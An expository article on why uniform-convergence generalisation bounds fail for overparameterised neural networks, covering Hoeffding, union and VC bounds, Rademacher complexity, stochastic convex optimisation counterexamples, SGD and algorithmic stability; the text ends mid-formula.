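# Why generalisation bounds over the whole weight space say nothing about trained neural networks, and what data-dependent bounds offer instead

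## What a generalisation bound promises, and why trained weights make it hard

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a machine-learning model can do on new data than on its training data. Statistical learning theory, the field that proves such theorems, grew out of work by the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the late 1960s, and its standard results work well for small models. A neural network computes its predictions from many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit a set of examples. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) points out that modern networks have far more weights than training examples and still predict well on unseen data, but that the classical bounds, applied to every setting of the weights at once, give no information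 about these networks.

### Risk, gap and vacuity

Take image classification. An example $z$ is a photograph together with its correct label, and some unknown probability distribution generates the examples independently of one another. A predictor $h$ maps photographs to labels. A loss $\ell(h,z)$ between 0 and 1 scores each answer; for the error rate, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The population risk $R(h)$ is the expected loss on a new example, and the empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples:

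$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_z\,\ell(h,z), \qquad \hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h,z_i).$$

The generalisation gap is the population risk $R(h)$ minus the empirical risk $\hat R(h)$. We can compute the empirical risk from the sample, but not the population risk, because we don't know the data distribution. A generalisation bound gives a number $B$ such that $R(h) \le \hat R(h) + B$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the sample. With $\delta = 0.05$, the inequality fails for at most one sample in twenty on average.

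A network is overparameterised when it has enough capacity to fit the training set in many different ways, which usually means that $d$, the number of weights, is much larger than $n$. Such a network can often reach zero training error, and a model that does so is called an interpolator. An interpolator's gap equals its population risk, so the bound on that risk is just $B$.

A bound on the error rate is vacuous when it is no lower than the error of guessing. With ten equally common labels, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a bound of 0.9 or more is vacuous. A bound of 1 or more is always vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous, but most classical bounds for neural networks are vacuous even by this lenient standard.

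### A predictor that came before the data

Suppose someone writes down every weight before anyone collects an example. The losses $X_i = \ell(h,z_i)$ are then independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean $R(h)$, and it remains to ask how far their average can stray from that mean. Wassily Hoeffding answered this in 1963. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality (a non-negative random quantity exceeds $a$ times its mean with probability at most $1/a$) gives

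$$P\big(R - \hat R \ge t\big) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n t}\;\mathbb{E}\prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{\lambda (R - X_i)}.$$

Because the losses are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, which is true of any mean-zero random number confined to an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n t}$, and the choice $\lambda = 4t$ makes this as small as possible, namely $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same argument works in the other direction, and the sum of the two tails is the two-sided form in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*. Setting that sum, $2e^{-2nt^2}$, equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

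$$|R(h) - \hat R(h)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.006. At 95% confidence, a predictor that mislabels 10% of the sample will therefore mislabel between 9.4% and 10.6% of new photographs. The formula depends only on $n$ and $\delta$, so the bound is the same for a network with a trillion weights as for a rule with a single threshold, provided both were fixed before the sample was drawn.

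### What training breaks, and the repair

In practice, training takes the sample and returns a predictor $\hat h$, and the derivation then fails at the step that split the product. Every factor now contains $\hat h$, which depends on all $n$ examples, so the factors are no longer independent. The expected loss of $\hat h$ on a training example also no longer equals its expected loss on a new one. Zhao (2026) explains this second failure in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. The gap has mean zero for fixed weights, but this no longer holds for weights that an algorithm chose using the sample.

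Suppose a predictor stores every training photograph with its label and guesses at random on any other photograph. With ten equally common labels, its empirical risk is 0 and its population risk is 0.9, whatever the value of $n$. Hoeffding's formula would have bounded the gap by 0.006, but the inequality does not apply because nobody could have written down this predictor before drawing the sample.

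One way to avoid this difficulty is to test the network on fresh data. If a developer keeps 10,000 examples out of training, the trained network does not depend on them, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between its error on them and its population risk to about 0.014 with 95% confidence. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proves a guarantee of this kind and notes that it holds regardless of the network's capacity. This is nearly enough for anyone who only wants to certify a particular model. It does not explain why fitting the training examples produced a good model, which people hope a bound based on the training sample will do.

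The classical repair starts from an inequality that Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, call trivial. Fix a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, a set of predictors that contains everything training could return. Then

$$R(\hat h) \;\le\; \hat R(\hat h) + \sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big(R(h) - \hat R(h)\big),$$

since the gap of $\hat h$ cannot exceed the largest gap in the class. What makes this useful is that the last term no longer mentions $\hat h$. The class came before the sample, so one can study its largest gap without knowing anything about training. A uniform convergence bound is a limit on that largest gap: it holds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every predictor in the class at the same time.

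The version above is one-sided, because it only limits how far population risk can exceed empirical risk. Nagarajan and Kolter define uniform convergence using the absolute value of the gap, which makes it two-sided. A two-sided bound can be large only because some predictor in the class does far worse on the sample than on new data, which a generalisation guarantee doesn't need to rule out.

### Counting every setting of the weights

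For a finite class the largest gap yields to the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Each predictor breaks the Hoeffding limit $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ predictors, the chance that any of them breaks it is at most $2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2nt^2}$, and solving for $t$ as before gives

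$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}|R(h) - \hat R(h)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This formula applies to neural networks even though their weights are real numbers in theory. As *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) observes, floating-point storage allows each weight only finitely many values, so every trained network belongs to a finite class. With 32 bits per weight there are $2^{32d}$ settings, and $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about $22.2\,d$.

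For a network with a million weights trained on 50,000 examples, the numerator is about 22.2 million and the denominator is 100,000, so the bound is the square root of 222, or about 14.9. The quantity it limits cannot exceed 1. With 50,000 examples, the bound drops below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 4,500 weights, and below 0.1 only for networks with fewer than about 45. With a million weights, getting the bound below 1 would take about 11 million examples. Even if each weight were stored in a single bit, the bound for the original network would still be 2.6.

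The bound can be tightened for interpolators, which fit every training example. A predictor with population error $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. A union bound over the bad predictors then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every interpolator in the class has error at most $(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) applies this to networks with a fixed number of allowed values per weight. For 200 weights of 32 bits, this bound is 0.09, compared with 0.21 from the square-root formula. For a million such weights it is 444, so it improves on the square-root formula only where that formula was already informative.

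These formulas depend only on the logarithm of the class size, so they can be useful even for large classes. A developer who compares a million finished models on 10,000 held-out examples and keeps the best one still has a guarantee of about 0.03 on the gap between its held-out and true error. For networks, however, the class size is exponential in $d$, so its logarithm is still proportional to $d$.

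Part of the excess arises because the union bound counts overlapping failures more than once. Two networks that differ only in the last bit of one weight fail on nearly the same samples, but the bound adds their failure probabilities as if they never failed together.

### Counting labellings: the bound of 1971

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, removed much of this waste by counting behaviours on a finite set of points. They had a draft of the result in July 1966 and announced it in 1968, before Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the proofs. For a class of two-label classifiers, the growth function $G(r)$ is the largest number of distinct labellings that the class can produce on any $r$ points. It never exceeds $2^r$. In the notation used here their theorem is

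$$P\Big(\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}|R(h)-\hat R(h)| > \varepsilon\Big) \;\le\; 4\,G(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8} \qquad \text{for } n \ge 2/\varepsilon^2.$$

The proof replaces the unknown population risk with the error rate on a second, imaginary sample of $n$ examples. If some predictor has a gap above $\varepsilon$ on the first sample, then with probability at least one half its error rates on the two samples differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$, so it is enough to control the difference between the samples. On the combined $2n$ points the class has at most $G(2n)$ distinct behaviours, however many predictors it contains. For any one behaviour, if the $2n$ points are split randomly into two halves, the error rates on the halves differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}$. A union bound over behaviours, with a factor of 2 for the first step, completes the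 proof.

The theorem is powerful because Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved that either $G(r) = 2^r$ for every $r$, or $G(r)$ grows no faster than a power of $r$. Which case holds depends on the VC dimension $k$, the largest number of points on which the class can produce all $2^k$ labellings. If $k$ is finite, $G(r)$ is at most $(er/k)^k$ once $r$ exceeds $k$. For the purposes of the bound, an infinite class with finite VC dimension therefore behaves like a finite class.

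For many classes the VC dimension is close to the number of parameters, but the two can differ. Linear classifiers on inputs with $D$ coordinates have VC dimension $D+1$. Zhao's counterexample, the family $\operatorname{sign}(\sin(ax))$, has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any labelling of suitably chosen points.

With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the 1971 inequality bounds the gap by about 0.13 for a class of VC dimension 10. For a linear classifier on images of 784 pixels, the bound is 0.86, which is useless for a two-label problem because guessing gives an error rate of 0.5. For networks whose units output only a sign, Zhao derives a VC dimension of order at most $d\log d$, where $d$ is the number of weights, so the bound needs more examples than weights to become informative. If the class can label $2n$ points in every possible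 way, then $G(2n) = 2^{2n}$ and the bound is about 3.3, whatever $n$ is.

### Matching random signs

The growth function takes the worst set of points that anyone could choose. Rademacher complexity uses the points at hand. Give each training example an independent random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus one with equal probability, and ask how well the best predictor in the class can line up its losses with the signs:

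$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i).$$

For losses between 0 and 1, the bound in the form that Leroux and colleagues give is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big(R(h) - \hat R(h)\big) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{H}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof again uses the second, imaginary sample. Swapping a training example with its counterpart in that sample flips the sign of the difference between their losses, but it changes nothing on average because both come from the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign. Separating the two samples then gives two copies of the complexity, hence the factor 2. This bounds the average of the largest gap. To get from the average to a single sample, the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality.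 Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most $1/n$, and a quantity that depends so little on each input stays close to its mean.

A class with a single predictor has complexity 0, and at $n = 50{,}000$ only the last term remains, about 0.016. If a class can be right or wrong on the training examples in any pattern, its best predictor errs on exactly the examples whose sign is plus, so the complexity is one half and the bound exceeds 1. Standard image networks come close to the second case, since they can fit randomly assigned labels.

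Between the extremes, the complexity can be small even when $d$ is huge. For linear predictors, Ebtekar and colleagues show that the complexity of the outputs is at most the largest weight norm in the class times the typical length of an input, divided by $\sqrt n$. The dimension $d$ does not appear in this bound. Adding the same fixed function to every predictor's output leaves the complexity unchanged, so the largest norm can be replaced by the radius of the class around any centre. For this reason, they warn against reading the bound as a reward for small weights. VC dimension has a similar invariance. Both quantities measure how much the members of a class differ from one another, not how simple each member is.

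### Four ways to depend on data

People use "data-dependent" to mean several things, and mixing them up causes much confusion about networks. The meanings differ in how much must be fixed before the sample is drawn.

| Kind of bound | Settled before the sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One number for the whole class | The class and the value of the bound | Plain union bound, VC bound |
| A number computed from the sample | The class and the formula | Bound with empirical Rademacher complexity |
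| A number that varies with the learned weights | The class and a formula that assigns each weight setting its own value | Union bound that treats sparse networks separately |
| A class shaped by the data or the algorithm | The training algorithm, and a rule that defines the class | Bound over the weights that training visits |

Computing the bound from the sample helps if the sample happens to be easy, but the bound is still one number for the whole class. The trained network gets the same bound as the worst network the architecture allows.

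A bound whose value varies with the weights avoids this while still covering the whole class. The union bound allows the failure probability $\delta$ to be divided unequally among predictors. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) gives a larger share to each sparse network, meaning one with few non-zero weights. It divides $\delta$ equally among the $d$ possible numbers $s$ of non-zero weights, and then, for each $s$, equally among the ways to place and store them. With $b$ bits per stored weight, $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ becomes $\ln d + s(\ln d + b\ln 2)$.

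For a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 examples, the square-root formula then bounds the gap by 0.19 for a network with 100 non-zero weights and by 19 for a network that uses them all. Both bounds come from one theorem that holds for every setting of the weights at once. So a bound can cover the whole weight space and still be small at the weights that training produces. The plain union and VC bounds are useless for large networks because they assign the same value to every setting, and that value has to be large enough for the worst one.

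The networks that got the smaller share have a worse bound, 19 instead of the 14.9 they would get from an equal division. The division must also be fixed before seeing the data, a point that *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) makes about structural risk minimisation, the classical method that splits a large class into smaller ones, gives each a weight in advance and picks the predictor with the lowest resulting bound. Giving the trained network a generous share after looking at it would bring back the problem with the lookup table. Ebtekar and colleagues add that such a preference protects against overfitting only when it happens to suit the problem, and the theorem gives no way to tell which preference will. PAC-Bayes bounds turn the division into a probability distribution over predictors, called the prior.

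*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) groups VC bounds, Rademacher bounds and many norm-based bounds together because their values depend only on the training set, the learned predictor and the class, not on the training algorithm. Accounting for the algorithm means restricting the class to the predictors it would produce. Nagarajan and Kolter take this to the limit by keeping only the predictors that a given algorithm outputs on samples from a given distribution. This class is fixed before the sample is drawn, so the ordinary theorems apply to it, but nobody could write it down without knowing the distribution.

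Leroux and colleagues survey a bolder version, in which the class $\mathcal{W}_S$ is the set of weights that training passes through on the actual sample $S$. Now the class itself depends on the data and the original difficulty returns one level up. The bounds in their survey share a template, up to constants:

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}_S}\big(R(w)-\hat R(w)\big) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of }\mathcal{W}_S + \text{dependence of }\mathcal{W}_S\text{ on }S + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

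Shrinking the set to the final weights alone would remove almost all the complexity and leave the whole difficulty in the dependence term, which is hard to evaluate for practical training methods. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) avoids this term by assuming stability, meaning that replacing a few training examples changes the visited set only slightly. Its bounds contain an adjustable whole number between 1 and $n$. They reduce to the older stability bounds for a single trained model when this number is 1, and to the classical Rademacher bound when it is $n$ and the class does not depend on the data.

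## Learning that succeeds where uniform convergence fails (2002–2016)

A class of predictors is learnable if some algorithm's expected population risk approaches that of the best predictor in the class as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every data distribution. In binary classification, learnability, uniform convergence and finite VC dimension are equivalent.

Uniform convergence implies learnability. If every gap in the class is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, then the predictor with the lowest empirical risk, the empirical risk minimiser, has a population risk within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. Conversely, a class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable. For any $n$, there are $2n$ points that the class can label in every possible way. Let the data distribution be uniform on those points, with labels fixed by coin flips. A sample of size $n$ contains at most $n$ of the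 points, and the labels of the rest are independent of it. Any algorithm therefore has expected error at least 1/4, although some predictor in the class has error 0.

This second argument depends on a worst-case distribution. The labels of real photographs are not random, so the equivalence does not prevent a network with an enormous VC dimension from learning to classify them.

Vapnik tried to extend the equivalence to general losses. He knew of exceptions, but they looked trivial. For example, if a class lacks uniform convergence but contains one predictor that beats all the others on every example, empirical risk minimisation always picks that predictor and succeeds. He excluded such cases with a stricter definition of success. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) showed in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that the exceptions also include ordinary-looking problems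 with no such dominant predictor.

### A coordinate the sample never reveals

Their example asks for the centre of a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions when each observation has some coordinates missing. The answer is a weight vector $w$ of length at most 1. To keep things simple, put the whole cloud at the origin, so that the right answer is $w=0$. Each example is then just a mask $\alpha$, made of $d$ independent coin flips, that reveals about half of the coordinates. The loss is the length of the revealed part of $w$:

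$$\ell(w,\alpha) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\alpha_j w_j^2}, \qquad \alpha_j\in\{0,1\}.$$

This loss is convex in $w$ and 1-Lipschitz, meaning it never changes by more than the distance $w$ moves. Problems with a convex Lipschitz loss and a bounded convex set of weights are called stochastic convex optimisation problems.

The vector $e_j$ has weight 1 on coordinate $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Its loss is 1 when the mask reveals $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, so its population risk is 1/2. If none of the $n$ masks reveals $j$, its empirical risk is 0.

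A given coordinate is missing from all $n$ masks with probability $2^{-n}$. For $n = 20$ that is about one in a million, so with $d = 10$ million we expect about 9.5 missing coordinates. The chance that there are none is about 1 in 14,000. For almost every sample, therefore, some weight vector has a gap of 1/2, and uniform convergence fails.

That vector is also an empirical risk minimiser, tied with the correct answer $w=0$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added the term $0.01\sum_j 2^{-j}(w_j-1)^2$ to the loss, which makes the minimiser unique and breaks the tie against $w=0$. Only this term depends on the weight of a coordinate that never appears, so without the length constraint the best weight there would be 1. The constrained minimiser therefore has length exactly 1. Since $\sqrt{x}\ge x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, the minimiser's population risk is at least $\mathbb{E}\sum_j\alpha_j w_j^2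 = 1/2$, while $w=0$ has risk at most 0.01.

Shrinking the class does not help much either. Over the ball of radius $r$, the largest gap is still at least $r/2$, and nobody can safely choose a tiny $r$ in advance because the cloud's centre might be at distance 1 from the origin.

### Why stochastic gradient descent still learns

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one example at a time and moves the weights a small step downhill on that example's loss. In a single pass it starts from $w_1=0$ and computes $w_{t+1} = \Pi(w_t - \eta g_t)$, where $g_t$ is the gradient (or subgradient, at a kink) of the loss on example $z_t$, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the result back into the unit ball. Let $u$ be any vector in the ball. Projection cannot increase the distance to $u$, and $g_t$ has length at most 1, so

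$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|w_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\langle g_t, w_t-u\rangle + \eta^2.$$

By convexity, $\ell(w_t,z_t)-\ell(u,z_t)\le\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle$. Summing over all $n$ steps makes the distances cancel in pairs, which leaves

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\ell(w_t,z_t)-\ell(u,z_t)\big)\le\frac{1}{2\eta n}+\frac{\eta}{2}.$$

So far this is a statement about the sample. But $w_t$ depends only on the examples before $z_t$, so $z_t$ is a fresh test example for $w_t$, and the expected value of $\ell(w_t,z_t)$ is the expected population risk of $w_t$. By convexity again, the average $\bar w$ of the iterates does at least as well as they do on average. With $\eta=1/\sqrt n$,

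$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\bar w) - R(u)\le \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 20 examples, SGD's expected loss is on average within 0.23 of the best weight vector's, whatever the dimension $d$. This works in the masked example because a coordinate that never appears contributes nothing to any gradient, so SGD leaves its weight at 0.

This argument, known as online-to-batch conversion, does not compare empirical and population risk across a class. It resembles testing on held-out data, except that each example is used first for testing and then for training.

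### From a million dimensions to 120

The masked example needs an enormous number of dimensions. With $d$ = 10 million, going from 20 training examples to 30 cuts the expected number of unseen coordinates from 9.5 to 0.01. The masked example therefore proves only that empirical risk minimisation needs a number of training examples that grows like $\log d$, which would be a modest requirement.

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, raised this to a number proportional to $d$. A $d$-dimensional space has only $d$ perpendicular directions, but it has room for at least $2^{d/6}$ unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/2. Each of Feldman's examples is a random subset $V$ of this collection, which contains each vector with probability 1/2, and the loss is

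$$\ell(w,V)=\max\Big\{\tfrac12,\ \max_{v\in V}\langle v,w\rangle\Big\}.$$

A vector $v$ from the collection has loss 1 on an example $V$ that contains it and 1/2 otherwise, so its population risk is 3/4. If no example contains it, its empirical risk is 1/2, the lowest possible. For $n\le d/6$, the probability that at least one vector is in none of the examples is above one half. Uniform convergence can therefore fail with 20 examples in 120 dimensions, while the masks needed about a million dimensions.

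Feldman proved similar lower bounds for smooth losses, for losses computable in time proportional to $d$, and for training with an added penalty on the absolute values of the weights, so the failure does not depend on an unusual loss. Without the Lipschitz condition, empirical risk minimisation can fail in two dimensions with any finite number of examples.

Feldman also showed that uniform convergence to accuracy $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, matching the known upper bound up to logarithms. For minimisers he proved only that $d/\varepsilon$ are necessary. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, closed the gap by proving that $d/\varepsilon+1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for every minimiser, again up to logarithms. This is fewer than $d/\varepsilon^2$ because telling a coin that lands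 heads with probability $\varepsilon$ from one with probability $2\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tosses, while telling apart two nearly fair coins that differ by $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$.

| Goal, in stochastic convex optimisation | Examples needed | For $d$ = 1 million, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight vector has a gap below $\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 million |
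| Every empirical risk minimiser is within $\varepsilon$ of the best | $d/\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 million |
| Some algorithm, such as one-pass SGD, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 |

### Do real algorithms find the bad minimisers?

In Feldman's construction, the origin is also a minimiser, and a good one. He asked whether a bad minimiser could be the only one in such low dimension, and whether gradient methods would ever reach a bad minimiser. The answer to both is yes, though it took a decade to establish.

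Full-batch gradient descent uses the average gradient over the whole sample at each of $T$ steps. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, constructed convex problems on which gradient descent with its usual settings overfits badly unless $n$ is at least of order $\sqrt d$. A few months later Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, raised this requirement to order $d$. With a step size of about $1/\sqrt T$ and at most about $n^{1.5}$ steps, gradient descent can have an excess risk of order $d/n+1/\sqrt n$, no better than that of the worst minimiser of the empirical risk.

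The mechanism is a kind of memorisation. After one full-batch step, the weights depend on every training example, and Livni's loss contains a term whose slope at those weights leads towards whichever bad minimiser the sample has. This cannot happen to SGD during its first pass, because its weights at any step do not depend on the examples it has yet to see.

SGD can lose that guarantee after the first pass. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that with step size $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is optimal for one pass, a single additional pass can raise the excess risk from order $1/\sqrt n$ to a constant. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order $1/(\eta T)+\eta\sqrt T$. The problems in their proof have dimension proportional to $n$. The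 question remains open for smooth losses.

One-pass SGD can have nearly optimal population risk and still fit its own training sample badly. Schliserman and colleagues constructed problems where this happens, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced the dimension required to about $n$. On these problems the model does worse on the training data than on new data. This gap is harmless but large in absolute value, so no two-sided bound on it can be small, even though one-pass SGD learns as well as any algorithm can, up to constants.

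Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, answered Feldman's question about uniqueness. They built a problem in $6n$ dimensions whose empirical risk has a single minimiser. With probability at least one half, this minimiser has constant excess risk, as does every weight vector whose empirical risk is within about $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum. A random solution that fits the data this closely would therefore fail, while SGD would succeed by fitting the data less closely. The choice of algorithm matters in this problem, contrary to a popular idea about neural networks that a typical solution that fits the data generalises and the algorithm is secondary.

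These are all worst-case results, with losses designed to make algorithms fail. When the loss depends on the weights only through a linear function of them, as in linear classification, uniform convergence does hold over bounded weights. *Thinking Outside the Ball* (Amir, Livni and Srebro, 2022) shows that gradient descent with early stopping learns such problems from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The proof uses uniform convergence over a ball that depends on the data distribution, whereas an ordinary norm ball can give a guarantee that needs $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) describes overparameterised examples, first published in 2019, where uniform convergence also fails for trained classifiers.

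### Stability

Online-to-batch conversion explains one pass of SGD and nothing beyond it. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proposed a more general tool in 2002. Write $A(S)$ for the predictor that algorithm $A$ returns on sample $S$, and $S^{(i)}$ for the sample after someone replaces $z_i$ with another example $z_i'$. The algorithm is $\beta$-uniformly stable if

$$|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)|\le\beta$$

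for every sample, every replacement and every test example $z$. (Bousquet and Elisseeff deleted an example instead of replacing it, which changes only the constant.) The definition involves no hypothesis class, though later bounds apply the same idea to the whole set of weights that training visits.

Stability bounds the expected gap, and the proof is short. Draw $z_i$ and $z_i'$ independently from the same distribution. Swapping their names changes nothing on average, so $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),z_i)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i')$. Also, $z_i'$ is a fresh example for $A(S)$, so $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),z_i')=\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))$. Subtracting the first from the second and averaging over $i$ gives

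$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S))-\hat R(A(S))\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z_i')-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i')\big]\le\beta.$$

This limits the average gap over random samples, which is weaker than a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ on the sample at hand.

Adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to a convex empirical risk makes its minimiser stable. The penalised risk rises by at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}D^2$ at distance $D$ from its minimiser. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, replacing one training example changes the difference in risk between two points at distance $D$ by at most $2LD/n$. The minimiser therefore moves by at most $4L/(\lambda n)$, and the loss on any example changes by at most $4L^2/(\lambda n)$. With $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, this method learns every stochastic convex problem to within order $1/\sqrt n$, as SGD does.

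In the masked example, the penalised minimiser is $w=0$, the right answer. The vector $e_j$ on an unseen coordinate still has a gap of 1/2 between its empirical and population risks, because the penalty adds the same amount to both. Uniform convergence therefore still fails, but this no longer prevents learning.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then proved that, for bounded losses, a problem is learnable if and only if some stable algorithm exists whose empirical risk approaches the minimum. Stable here means that replacing one training example changes the loss only slightly, on average over the choice of example. One step in the proof makes any algorithm that learns stable by running it on only $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ examples. Replacing any of the others has no effect, so for losses between 0 and 1 the average change is at most $1/\sqrt n$. The algorithm then learns at a slower rate, because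 it uses only 100 examples from a sample of 10,000.

The theorem doesn't imply that every successful algorithm is stable. One-pass SGD with step size $\eta=1/\sqrt n$ learns non-smooth convex problems at the best possible rate, yet Vansover-Hager and colleagues point out that stability bounds are useless for analysing it during that pass.

### What long training does to stability

For smooth losses stability works better. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, showed that SGD is stable when it runs for few enough steps. Imagine two runs on samples that differ in one example, with the same random choices of which example to use. When both runs use a shared example, a gradient step on a smooth convex loss cannot push their weights further apart, provided the step is small enough. Only the differing example can, by at most $2\alpha_t L$ at step $t$, where $\alpha_t$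 is the step size, and SGD picks it with probability $1/n$. Multiplying the expected distance by $L$ gives the bound on expected loss that *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, restates:

$$\beta\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

With $L=1$ and a constant step size of 0.01, the bound grows by 0.02 with each pass over the data. It is 0.2 after ten passes and 1 after fifty, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. More data doesn't help unless the step size shrinks as $n$ grows, because a pass over a larger sample also takes more steps. Without smoothness, the bound gains a term of order $\eta\sqrt T$. To keep that term small and still learn at the best rate, full-batch gradient descent needs about $n^2$ tiny steps. For $n=1{,}000$, that means a billion single-example gradient evaluations, compared with a thousand for one-pass SGD.

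The main part of the argument fails for neural networks because their loss is not convex in the weights. A step on a shared example can then push the two runs apart, and the separation compounds. If each step increases the distance by 1%, a thousand steps multiply it by about 21,000. A bound has to allow for this worst case.

El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, note that non-convex stability bounds are typically vacuous when the number of steps far exceeds $n$, which is when large networks are expected to reach zero training error. They also object that these proofs require the weights to stay close, because reordering the units in a hidden layer can move the weights a long way without changing any prediction.

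Their own analysis does not use the number of training steps. They study the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights, an idealisation of the result of very long training. Their networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is stable if its early layers form a stable sub-network and the next layer's weight matrix is close to rank one, so that the layer passes on little more than a single number. They also construct an unstable network whose early layers are stable but whose next layer is not close to rank one.

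The result is conditional because El Harzli and colleagues assume that the early layers are stable and don't derive this from training. Their bound also multiplies the instability of the early layers by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. This factor is about 500,000 for a ten-layer network whose second layer has rank exactly one, if a network with layer norms of at most 2 could fit the data.

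Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute stability instead of deriving it. Their software tracks a region that provably contains all the weights training could reach if someone replaced up to $k$ examples, and this limits how much the loss can change. Such a certificate $s(S)$ concerns one sample, so they also check nearby samples $S^*$, discounted by the number of examples $h(S,S^*)$ in which they differ. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the observed sample $S$,

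$$\mathbb{E}\big[R-\hat R\big]\le \sup_{S^*}\Big(s(S^*)\,e^{-\gamma h(S,S^*)}\Big)\cdot\exp\!\Big(\gamma\sqrt{\tfrac n2\ln\tfrac1\delta}+\tfrac{n\gamma^2}{8}\Big).$$

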